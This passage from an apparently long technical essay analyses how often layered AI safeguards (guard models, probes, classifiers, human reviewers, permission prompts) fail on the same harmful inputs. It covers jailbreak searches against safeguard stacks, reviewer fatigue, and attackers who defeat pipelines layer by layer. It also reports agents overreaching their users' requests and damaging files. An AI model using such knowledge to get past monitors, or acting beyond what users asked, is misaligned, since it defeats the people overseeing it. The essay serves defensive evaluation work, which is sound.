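Retraining the guard can reduce this overlap. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings. The guard's miss rate fell from 76% to 11% on indirect requests that the model answered and that were not in the training data, but its false alarm rate on harmless questions that contain alarming words rose from 0.4% to 9%.

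### Three kinds of overlap under attack

An attacker doesn't send a fixed set of requests, so testers have to decide which failures to compare. Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities:

- **Same behaviour.** An attacker looks for a different prompt against each safeguard, and testers record whether both safeguards fail on the same harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for a particular crime.
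- **Same prompt.** Every safeguard receives the same prompts, and testers record which prompts get past both. This is the joint miss rate $j$.
- **Assembled stack.** The attacker looks for prompts that get past the whole stack as deployed.

These measures are not interchangeable. Suppose one prompt elicits forbidden instructions despite safeguard A and a different prompt elicits the same instructions despite safeguard B, but each safeguard catches the prompt that beats the other. The same-behaviour overlap is then complete and the same-prompt overlap is zero. An attacker facing the assembled stack might or might not find a third prompt that beats both. Some safeguards also alter the prompt or the answer, so a later layer may receive text that it never received when testers ran it alone.

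Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards and 100 harmful behaviours. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak refusal training, and they repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more often. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that reminds the model to refuse, and an "aggregator" that runs the model on several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. They used automated searches to produce the attacks.

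The same-behaviour comparison required knowing how much two attacks would agree with no safeguard present. In three runs on unprotected Vicuna, the search succeeded on about 74% of behaviours, and phi between the results of two runs averaged 0.62. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and no pair differed clearly from the repeat runs.

That means the experiment can't attribute the safeguards' overlap to the safeguards themselves, but it doesn't show that they are independent. Five of the six safeguards other than the guard left the attack's success rate at about 74%, so comparing two of them was much like comparing two runs on the unprotected model.

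Some behaviours are also easier to elicit than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded against unprotected Vicuna, the average phi for these 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2 the same adjustment reduced it by only 34%, so a developer can't assume a 71% drop for another stack.

### The same 800 prompts

For the same-prompt comparison, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against unprotected Vicuna. They then ran all 800 prompts through every safeguard. A breach is a harmful answer that reaches the user.

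| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Breaches | Phi with breaches of the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 588 | – |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 588 | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 588 | 1.000 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 582 | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 569 | 0.942 |
| Refusal-reminder prompt | 0 | 570 | 0.645 |
| Aggregator | 0 | 456 | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 11 | 0.071 |

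The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a phi of 1 with each other because neither blocked anything, so both rows repeat the unprotected model's results. The value is therefore not evidence that they share a blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in such a comparison, because doing so reveals safeguards that do nothing.

The guard's phi of 0.071 is the highest value possible when one rate is 1.4% and the other is 73.5%, so it does not indicate that the guard is nearly independent of the model. A breach behind the guard requires the guard to let the prompt through and the model to comply, so all 11 of the guard's breaches are by definition also breaches of the unprotected model.

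To compare the guard with the model's refusals, we have to count what the guard let through, whether or not the model then complied. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't calculate this, but we can from their figures.

| | Model complies | Model does not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard lets through | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Guard blocks | 577 | 209 | 786 |
| Total | 588 | 212 | 800 |

The model complied with 11 of the 14 prompts that got past the guard, or 79%, which is close to its overall compliance rate of 73.5%. If the guard and the model failed independently, an average of 10.3 prompts would get past both. The phi coefficient between their failures is 0.015, so these data show no clear dependence between the guard and the model's refusals.

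These results don't establish independence either. The guard let through only 14 prompts, so the model's true rate of compliance with such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 95%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 800 prompts tested cover only 100 behaviours. The guard also reads the model's answer, so the failures of a filter that reads only the prompt might overlap differently with the model's.

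Vicuna complied with nearly three quarters of these prompts, so even if its refusals were exactly independent of the guard's errors, they would stop only about a quarter of the prompts the guard missed.

On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, or 64%. But the breaches that still occurred with the probe in place had a phi of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. If the probe only blocks prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, this implies at least 93% of the harmful answers still got through. As with Karne's monitors, the model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. A tester who looked only at the block rate would have greatly overestimated the protection the probe added.

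The token-anomaly filter blocked fewer prompts on Llama-2 (295) but stopped more of the attacks that would have succeeded, and its phi was 0.520. Two filters around the same model can therefore be correlated with its refusals in opposite directions.

### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the stack without the guard model, because it was so much stronger than the other safeguards. Attacks on the six remaining safeguards separately had defeated all six on 47% of behaviours. An attack on the six combined succeeded on 57%, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard. On Llama-2, the corresponding figures were 1.3% for the separate attacks and 6.3% for the attack on the combined stack.

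They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but some of it could come from luck in the searches. Their method counts a behaviour as safe if any one of the six separate searches fails, even by chance. Suppose we ran the search twice on unprotected Vicuna and kept only the behaviours on which both runs succeeded. With a success rate of 74% and a phi of 0.62, the expected share is

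$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 = 0.67.$$

Repeating the attack would appear to lower the success rate from 74% to 67%, even with no safeguard present. The four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked as assembled stacks show gaps of about the same size. For example, separate attacks on the two text filters implied a joint failure rate of 65%, but the assembled pair failed on 72%.

Harmless prompts give better evidence of interaction because they involve no search. When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. When run together, they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone.

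Whatever causes the gap, a developer can't treat the overlap of separate attacks, or the Fréchet ceiling calculated from them, as an upper bound on the stack's failure rate, because an attacker who works on the assembled stack creates inputs that those attacks didn't include.

The guard's own miss rate depended heavily on the attack. The main search got past it on 3% of behaviours, while a different automated search, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts, got past it on 19%. If the guard is the best layer, the upper limit on the whole stack's failure rate also rises from 3% to 19%.

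These results come from small models and single exchanges. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* notes that only one of the seven safeguards is a language-model judge and none is a layer of hand-written rules.

### What laboratories publish

Sharma and colleagues report one of the clearest layer-by-layer results. They randomly sampled prompts that human testers had sent to Anthropic's prototype and measured how often the attacks succeeded as they added safeguards. An attack counted as successful if it produced an answer at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training.

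| System | Attacks that succeed | Share of the previous row's successes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% | – |
| With safety training, including refusals | 14% | 88% |
| With an input classifier added | 2% | 14% |
| With an output classifier added | 0.5% | 25% |

The last column approximates the conditional miss rates in the bound $j \le p\,c_2\,c_3$. The refusal-trained model missed 14% of the prompts, the input classifier missed about 14% of those, and the output classifier missed about a quarter of those that both had missed. Multiplying these rates gives 0.5% without assuming independence, because each rate is for the prompts that the earlier layers missed.

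To tell from these figures whether the layers are dependent, we would also need the input classifier's miss rate on all the harmful prompts. If that rate were 14%, the classifier and the model's refusals would be independent, while a rate of 2% would mean strong positive dependence.

Two features of the test limit what a developer can conclude from it. Even the model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because the testers had changed their questions to avoid the classifiers. Many of the other prompts were therefore not attacks that a safeguard had to stop. The prototype was also very strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic.

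A later version was more practical, adding only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues tested it on automated attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons, after removing prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals missed 86% of these attempts, and fewer than 5% got past both the model and the classifiers. The classifiers therefore missed fewer than 6% of the attempts that the refusals had missed. Used as a cap on the conditional miss rate, 6% would mean that at most 6 in 10,000 attempts get past two safeguards that each miss 1%, but only if the cap still held for a model that rarely complies.

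*Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an attack as successful only if the model gives a harmful answer and the classifier fails to flag it. Its success rates are therefore joint miss rates for the model and one classifier. The rate was about 1.4% with the best version of its probe.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, often test refusals separately from the filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a stack of trained refusals, classifiers that read activations, and scans of conversations. But OpenAI ran its standard tests of disallowed content on the model without the classifiers or scans. On a deliberately difficult set of requests about violent crime, the largest model gave an unsafe answer 6.6% of the time. The card's main jailbreak test also leaves out the production classifiers, and OpenAI describes it as measuring one layer of robustness.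 Because these tests exclude the filters, their results can't show how much protection the filters add.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) divides its reporting in a similar way. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra classifiers. The card reports the standard harmlessness tests for Mythos, and for Fable it discusses how often the classifiers block legitimate requests.

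Outsiders can't easily measure how often refusals and filters fail together. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* explains that the company's earlier tests of commercial models could not separate the classifiers' performance from that of other safeguards, because the systems are closed. A developer can turn off blocking in a test environment, send the same prompts to every layer and record each verdict. Publishing the full two-by-two table of the model's refusals against each filter's verdicts would not reveal how to get past either.

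## Does human review catch what the machines miss?

People and language models learn to recognise harm in different ways, so developers might hope that a human reviewer will make mistakes on different inputs than the models do. Any benefit from this depends first on which inputs the reviewer sees.

Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful inputs and human reviewers see only what it flags. The reviewers then miss everything the classifier misses, so their conditional miss rate is 100%. Even if they recognise every harmful input they see, both safeguards miss the same 100 in every 10,000 harmful inputs, which is the Fréchet ceiling. Better reviewers can't reduce that number, because the workflow causes the overlap.

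Reviewers can even add misses if they can release what the classifier flagged. If the classifier misses 1% of harmful inputs and reviewers wrongly release 20% of those it flags, the system lets through 1% + 99% × 20% = 20.8% of all harmful inputs. This is far above the Fréchet ceiling, which assumes that one catch is enough to stop an input, whereas here the classifier and the reviewer both have to catch it. Such reviews may be worthwhile because they spare users false alarms, but they don't add protection against harm. Testers who count a request for human review as a catch, as Yang's primary definition does, also assume that the reviewer decides correctly.

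Operators can also check a random sample of unflagged inputs. If reviewers read a share $s$ of them and miss a share $r$ of the harmful ones they read, their conditional miss rate $c$ and the joint miss rate $j$ are

$$c = 1 - s(1-r), \qquad j = p\,c.$$

With a 5% sample and reviewers who miss 20%, $c$ is 96% and $j$ is 0.0096, or 96 joint misses in 10,000. Perfect reviewers would only reduce this to 95. To halve the joint misses, reviewers who miss 20% would have to read 62.5% of all unflagged traffic, most of it harmless. If they read the sample after the system has answered, they can find harm but not prevent it.

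Operators could instead sample the unflagged inputs with the highest suspicion scores. That catches more if most misses fall just below the threshold, but reviewers would never see an attack that the classifier scores as entirely harmless.

If people read every input, the workflow no longer determines their conditional miss rate, so someone has to measure it. The result may depend on whether reviewers see the machine's verdict before they judge.

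### People and machines judging the same items

In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues compared people's mistakes with those of image classifiers. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, into the error consistency described earlier. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they coincide.

Later studies find moderate overlap. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests vision models on images unlike their training data, reports consistency values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. In *HumanVQA* (2026), 20 models and a group of people answered questions about images. The highest values between a model and the human consensus were about 0.4. A single participant's consistency with the other participants was 0.63 and 0.51 in two viewing conditions, but below 0.4 when people saw the image briefly.

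A second person may therefore share more of the first person's mistakes than a machine does. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), on combining human and machine decisions, calls the opposite pattern highly unlikely. Error consistency also varies widely between pairs of people, ranging from 0.15 to 0.81 in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026).

Steyvers and colleagues (2022) studied how human and machine judgements can complement each other. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that combining the two can beat either alone if their errors differ and the difference can be exploited. Most of this research looks for a rule that picks the right judge for each item, and the rules that Shi and colleagues tested gained little on average. A stack that blocks an item whenever either judge flags it doesn't need such a rule, but it raises more false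 alarms.

Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, such as whether a household robot should carry out a plan or whether an AI's message is deceptive. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The correlation (phi) between the errors of people and models was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between those of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

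The human answer was wrong on 63% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with 37.5% of all items, so Sonnet's errors were on items that were also much harder than average for people. Gemini, another company's model, was wrong on about 76% of Sonnet's errors in the held-out items. People therefore corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did.

These error rates are high partly because the researchers kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. The rates count false alarms as well as misses, and whether people caught what Sonnet missed depended on the task. On household tasks that specified the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. On reports about insider trading, Sonnet detected four deceptive messages that people missed, and people detected none that Sonnet missed.

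Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people without special training and four models to tell photographs from AI-generated images. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. All four models missed 38.8% of the fakes. If their errors were independent, all four would have missed 9.9%.

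Tan and colleagues' figures for misses alone suggest a meaningful overlap between the errors of people and models, although they describe those errors as largely uncorrelated. Fakes from some image generators are harder for both to detect. Gemini 3 Flash missed 86% of the fakes from one generator, and people missed about half of them. For another generator, the model missed none and people missed 7%. If a person's misses and this model's were independent within each generator's images, 20% of fakes would get past both, averaged over the six generators, compared with 15% if their misses were independent overall. The person would miss 48% of the fakes the model missed, compared with 35% of all fakes.

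One exception is in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), where a pair of models and a majority of experts were both wrong on 20 of 89 research pitches. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be 19.3. The sample is too small to rule out moderate dependence in either direction.

Negative dependence seems hard to produce on purpose. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. Prompts designed to reverse this, such as one telling the model to reason against the human view, made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

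The evidence therefore indicates that when people review every input blind, their misses are positively correlated with a model's, but usually less strongly than two models' misses are with each other. If two safeguards each missed 1% of harmful inputs, a phi between 0.26 and 0.41 would mean 27 to 42 joint misses per 10,000 harmful inputs, compared with 60 at a phi of 0.60. The figure of 42 isn't a reliable upper limit, because the phi behind it comes from tasks on which people and models were each wrong about a third of the time.

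### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict

The longest line of research on assisted review concerns mammography, where a program marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a specialist decides whether to call the patient back. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, split the reader's miss rate $q$ according to what the program did. If the program misses a share $p$ of cancers, and the reader misses a share $r_1$ of the cancers it marks and a share $r_2$ of those it misses, then

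$$q = (1-p)\,r_1 + p\,r_2.$$

The last term, $p\,r_2$, is the joint miss rate. If a classifier can block an input by itself, only that term matters. In mammography the program only advises, so a cancer goes undetected whenever the reader misses it, even if the program marked it.

Strigini and colleagues first considered a simpler model in which the reader examines the X-ray alone and then checks the program's marks. They rejected it because nobody could be sure that readers kept the two steps separate. Even if readers did, cancers that are hard for the program might also be hard for the reader, so multiplying the two miss rates would still be wrong.

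Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues then measured $r_1$ and $r_2$ in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Twenty readers examined 60 cases with the program's marks, and 19 others examined the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases were cancers, chosen so that the program missed 20 of the 30.

Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison with two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with short reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how often reviewers were wrong when the machine was right and when it was wrong. For mammography, the figures are shares of cancers missed.

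| Reviewers | Machine right, output hidden | Machine right, output shown | Machine wrong, output hidden | Machine wrong, output shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 10% | 19% | 43% | 61% |
| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers | 24% | 16% | 63% | 79% |
| Shi and colleagues, divided questions | 22% | 11% | 64% | 78% |

The columns with hidden output show the effect of difficulty, because the machine could not have influenced those reviewers. Readers who did not see the program's marks missed 43% of the cancers that the program missed, compared with 10% of those it detected. When reviewers saw the machine's output, they missed or misjudged more of the items that the machine got wrong.

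In Shi and colleagues' data, better answers on other items almost hid this effect in overall accuracy, which changed from 62.5% to 61.7% with candidate answers and to 64.5% with divided questions. Among detailed plans that were unsafe for a robot to carry out, the share that people missed rose from 10% to 19% with candidate answers and to 15% with divided questions. The researchers did not confirm that raters were assigned to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these changes.

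The mammography comparison has the same weakness. Readers with the program also missed more of the cancers that it had marked correctly, although this could be chance. The odds ratio between the program's misses and the readers' is about 6.8 in both groups, so the readers with the program may simply have been weaker. But the groups differed most on cancers in cases where the program had placed no marks. Readers without the program missed 54% of those, and readers with it missed 79%, perhaps because they took the absence of marks as reassurance.

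A larger trial avoided the problem because each of its 50 readers examined the same 180 cases both with and without the program. The trial found no significant average effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed it in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and found two opposite effects. For the 44 less discriminating readers, the program raised the chance of catching one of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it lowered the chance of catching one of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points. The analysis was exploratory, and six readers are few, but a second safeguard matters most in hard cases.

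Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists misgraded 80% of mammograms, compared with 20% when it was right. The most experienced misgraded 55% and 18%, respectively. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 cases, much more often than a good classifier would be.

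*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals below what they achieved unaided. In that study, wrong advice was worse than no advice, which the previous comparison alone doesn't show.

This can happen even to a careful reviewer. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a person who combines their own impression with an AI's output as if the two were independent. When both rest partly on the same misleading clue, the person counts it twice. In the model, a weak AI can make such a person less accurate than they would be without it, and the more the two sources overlap, the more accurate the AI has to be to help.

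Assisted review therefore supports positive dependence even more strongly than blind review does, but no cap from a blind test applies to it. If reviewers missed 79% of what a classifier with a 1% miss rate missed, 79 of every 10,000 harmful inputs would get past both.

### People approving an agent's actions

AI agents often ask their users for permission before they act. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to decide on each action individually let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions automatically and let through about 46% of the overreaching ones.

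Given these two rates, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. The rates also don't exactly measure missed harm, since some people may have been happy with the extra actions.

A third group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files. This group let through the largest share of excess actions, about 60%. For 114 of their 140 rules, they chose "ask", which sent the decision back to them later. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went through.

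People and monitors can also fail together because neither has enough context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which studied 290 reports of agents damaging files, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A classifier that reads only the one-line command could miss the danger for the same reason, so the missing context would be a common cause of both failures.

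User review contributed to 105 of those 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. This made their conditional miss rate 100%, the same as with no reviewer.

Past approvals are also risky training data for a monitor. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A monitor trained on such approvals would learn to miss the same problems its users had missed.

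### Fatigue and workload

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests begin to approve them without looking, as a core vulnerability. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect but does not test it on people. In its model, a system that refers 500 actions a day to a reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer stops reading carefully. Tan and colleagues found no decline over 20 images, but reviewing 20 images takes much less time than a working day.

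Fatigue makes human reviewers on the same shift more likely to miss the same harmful inputs. Suppose two reviewers are both rested for 90% of harmful inputs and both tired for the other 10%, and each misses 5% when rested and 50% when tired. Each misses 9.5% overall. If their misses are independent at each level of fatigue, both miss 2.7% of harmful inputs, three times the 0.9% found by multiplying their overall rates.

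A classifier doesn't get tired, so reviewer fatigue alone doesn't make the two safeguards' misses dependent. They do become dependent if the busiest periods also bring the hardest inputs. Suppose a tenth of harmful inputs arrive during a flood of new attacks, when the classifier misses 5.5% and the reviewer misses 50%. At other times, the classifier misses 0.5% and the reviewer misses 5%. The classifier still misses 1% overall, but about 30 harmful inputs in 10,000 get past both, compared with 9.5 if the classifier's miss rate had stayed at 1% throughout.

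An adaptive attacker could create such periods deliberately. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

The obvious remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's output, but telling them to do so may not be enough. The readers in the mammography studies were told to examine the X-rays in the normal way before looking at the program's marks, and the marks still seem to have influenced them.

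Changing how the advice looks may not be enough either. Shi and colleagues put Sonnet's candidate answers in random order and hid its confidence. On a test of deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate still chose the right one only 11% of the time. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but did not rise significantly where it was wrong.

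Giving reviewers evidence without a verdict looks more promising. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its conclusion. They also suggest asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them any advice, and say that both methods still need testing on confident but wrong answers.

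A developer can get a firmer guarantee by having the system record the reviewer's blind verdict and block the input if either the reviewer or the classifier objects. The reviewer may then look at the classifier's output and add a block, but can't remove one. Seeing the output therefore can't undo a catch, so the joint miss rate can't exceed the one measured in a blind test on the same inputs. However, this rule produces more false alarms. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the models never rejected a real photograph, but people rejected 36% of them, and all those rejections would stand under this rule.

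## How much evidence does a limit on dependence need?

If the true joint miss rate is $j_0$, the chance of seeing no joint miss in $n$ independently drawn harmful inputs is $(1-j_0)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most $j_0$, a tester needs enough inputs to bring that chance down to 5%. For any confidence level $C$, Kristiansen, Natvig and Holone, in *A Component-based Approach for Assessing Reliability of Compound Software*, give the number as

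$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-j_0)}.$$

Each joint miss that turns up raises the number of inputs needed for the same claim.

| Joint misses seen | Inputs needed for a limit of 0.001 | Inputs needed for a limit of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | about 63,000 |

Small tests add nothing. With no joint miss in 299 inputs, the limit is 1%, which two separate miss rates of 1% already guarantee.

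As Littlewood and colleagues explain in their paper on assessing diverse software, 95% confidence in a claim means that the test would probably have refuted the claim if it were false. It doesn't mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true.

### Testing B on what A missed

Both safeguards can fail only on inputs that A misses, so a tester can run A on every input and B only on A's misses. If A misses 29 inputs and B catches all of them, B's miss rate on inputs that A misses is at most 10% with 95% confidence, because a 10% miss rate would produce that result with probability $0.9^{29}$, or about 0.047. If A misses 1% of harmful inputs, the joint miss rate is then at most 0.1% with the same confidence.

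This cuts B's work from 2,995 inputs to 29, which matters most when B is a human reviewer. It reduces A's work by almost nothing, because finding 29 of A's misses takes 2,900 harmful inputs on average, and about 3,800 for a 95% chance of finding that many.

A plan that allows no misses by B will often reject a good pair. The last two columns below give the chance that B passes if its true conditional miss rate is 1% (independence) or 5%.

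| Misses by B allowed | A's misses needed | Average inputs run through A | B passes if true rate is 1% | B passes if true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 2,900 | 75% | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 4,600 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 6,100 | 98% | 41% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 29, then extends the test to 46 after one miss and to 61 after a second, would pass a safeguard with a true miss rate of 10% about 9% of the time, not 5%.

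The calculation also assumes that A's miss rate is known. Suppose the only evidence for it is that A missed 29 of these same 2,900 inputs. With 97.5% confidence in each limit, and so 95% in both together, A's miss rate is at most about 1.4% and B's conditional miss rate is at most about 12%. Multiplying these gives a limit of 0.0017 on the joint miss rate, whereas counting joint misses directly over the 2,900 inputs gives a limit of about 0.001. Multiplying is therefore worthwhile mainly when A's miss rate comes from a much larger test, or when the developer already has a collection of A's misses. That collection must be a random sample of A's misses, not a list from testers who were looking for one kind of weakness.

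It usually helps to run the better safeguard first. If A missed 10% of inputs, B's conditional miss rate would have to be at most 1% to reach the same joint limit, and B would have to catch 299 of A's misses without an error.

### Why finding no correlation is not enough

Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful inputs, and their misses have a phi of 0.1. About 11 in 10,000 harmful inputs then get past both, which is 11 times the rate under independence. But a test on 1,000 harmful inputs has about a one in three chance of finding no joint miss, and the estimated phi would then be slightly negative.

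A tester who put the observed rate of zero into a bound would be claiming that the pair never fails together, but the upper confidence limit from the same test is 0.3%. A smaller test raises this limit but makes an observed rate of zero more likely, so a bound built on observed rates would reward developers for testing less. The equivalence test in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* failed to establish independence partly because joint misses were scarce.

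Showing that two safeguards are nearly independent takes many test inputs. Suppose the safeguards are independent, and the developer wants to show that their joint miss rate is at most twice the product of their individual miss rates, or 2 in 10,000. About 15,000 harmful inputs without a joint miss would be enough, but even an independent pair has only a 22% chance of producing no joint misses in that many inputs. For an 80% chance of success, the developer needs about 97,000 harmful inputs and can allow up to 12 joint misses. A would miss about 970 of those inputs, and B would have to judge them.

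### Errors in judging and sampling

*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists two assumptions behind such claims: that the tester recognises every failure, and that each test case is as likely to come up in the test as in real use.

Automated graders can fail to recognise joint misses. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a person relabel 618 answers, mostly ones on which their grader had been inconsistent or had declined to judge. The grader had recognised 342 of the 494 answers that the person considered harmful, or 69%. If a grader recognised only 69% of joint misses, a clean run of 2,995 inputs would support a limit of about 0.0014 instead of 0.001. The correction would probably be smaller on easier answers.

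Test inputs can also resemble each other. If a developer writes 30 versions of each of 100 harmful requests, and all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the 3,000 inputs amount to 100 tests and support a limit of only 3%. Most cases lie between this extreme and full independence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can build their doubts about whether tests are independent into a conservative limit.

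### Changed thresholds, models and inputs

As shown earlier, a limit on the joint miss rate still holds when thresholds are tightened, but a limit on the conditional miss rate may not. Suppose A misses 100 of 10,000 inputs and B misses 10 of those 100. If operators tighten A's threshold until it misses only 20, including the 10 that B also misses, B's conditional miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. The joint miss rate is still 10 in 10,000, so the joint rate is the one to carry over to the stricter threshold.

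An updated model may miss inputs that the old one caught. If the new version of A misses a share $\delta$ of harmful inputs that the old version caught, then

$$j_{\text{new}} \le j_{\text{old}} + \delta.$$

To estimate $\delta$, the developer only needs to rerun A on the old test set. If the old limit is 0.1% and $\delta$ is at most 0.3%, the new limit is 0.4%. Running B on the inputs that A newly misses would probably lower this limit. The old test set stops being useful once the developer has tuned either safeguard on it.

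The developer also has to know which version is running. When Yang requested one version of Claude Opus as a judge, an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those, only the model name in the log showed the substitution. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the collection on which the rules were weakest, compared with 32% in another collection. Conditions can also affect results without an update. In two rounds recorded under the same version name, Opus missed 48 and 72 of the same 560 harmful actions.

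New kinds of input are harder to allow for. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) derive limits for systems that receive a different mix of inputs in use than in testing. Suppose 3,000 test inputs are split equally among ten classes and produce no joint misses. The limit on the joint miss rate is 0.1% for that mix. But the data are also consistent with a joint miss rate of 1% in one class, which had only 300 tests, and none in the others. If that class grows from 10% to 20% of harmful inputs, the limit doubles to 0.2%, and if it makes up all of them, the limit is 1%. These results give no limit for a class that the test left out.

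### Attackers who choose the inputs

Some security specialists object to applying probabilities to deliberate attacks at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the defender still doesn't know which attack will come next, even if the attacker does. They apply the difficulty functions described earlier to two intrusion detectors, whose joint miss rate is an average over attacks:

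$$j = \sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that the next attack is $x$. The detectors determine the two difficulty functions, but attackers determine $P$. When attackers change $P$, they change both miss rates and the covariance between them.

Suppose A and B each miss 100 of 10,000 possible inputs and share one of those misses. If every input is equally likely, the joint miss rate is 1 in 10,000, the same as under independence. An attacker who sends only inputs that A misses raises the rate to 1 in 100. An attacker who finds the shared miss and keeps sending it raises the rate to 100%. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that after someone discovers a security hole, others may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it. The time to the first successful attack therefore matters more than the average success rate of past attacks.

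Even an attacker who guesses at random can succeed by making many attempts. If the joint miss rate is 0.001, the highest value consistent with 2,995 clean tests, then 2,995 independent attempts of the same kind have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

With feedback, an attacker needs far fewer attempts. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks, and the attacker can tell which one blocked an attempt and change the part that alerts B without alerting A again, getting past both may take about 200 attempts, 100 for each. It would take 10,000 if both had to miss the same attempt by chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 attack by McKenzie and colleagues that defeated a pipeline of safeguards stage by stage in this way.

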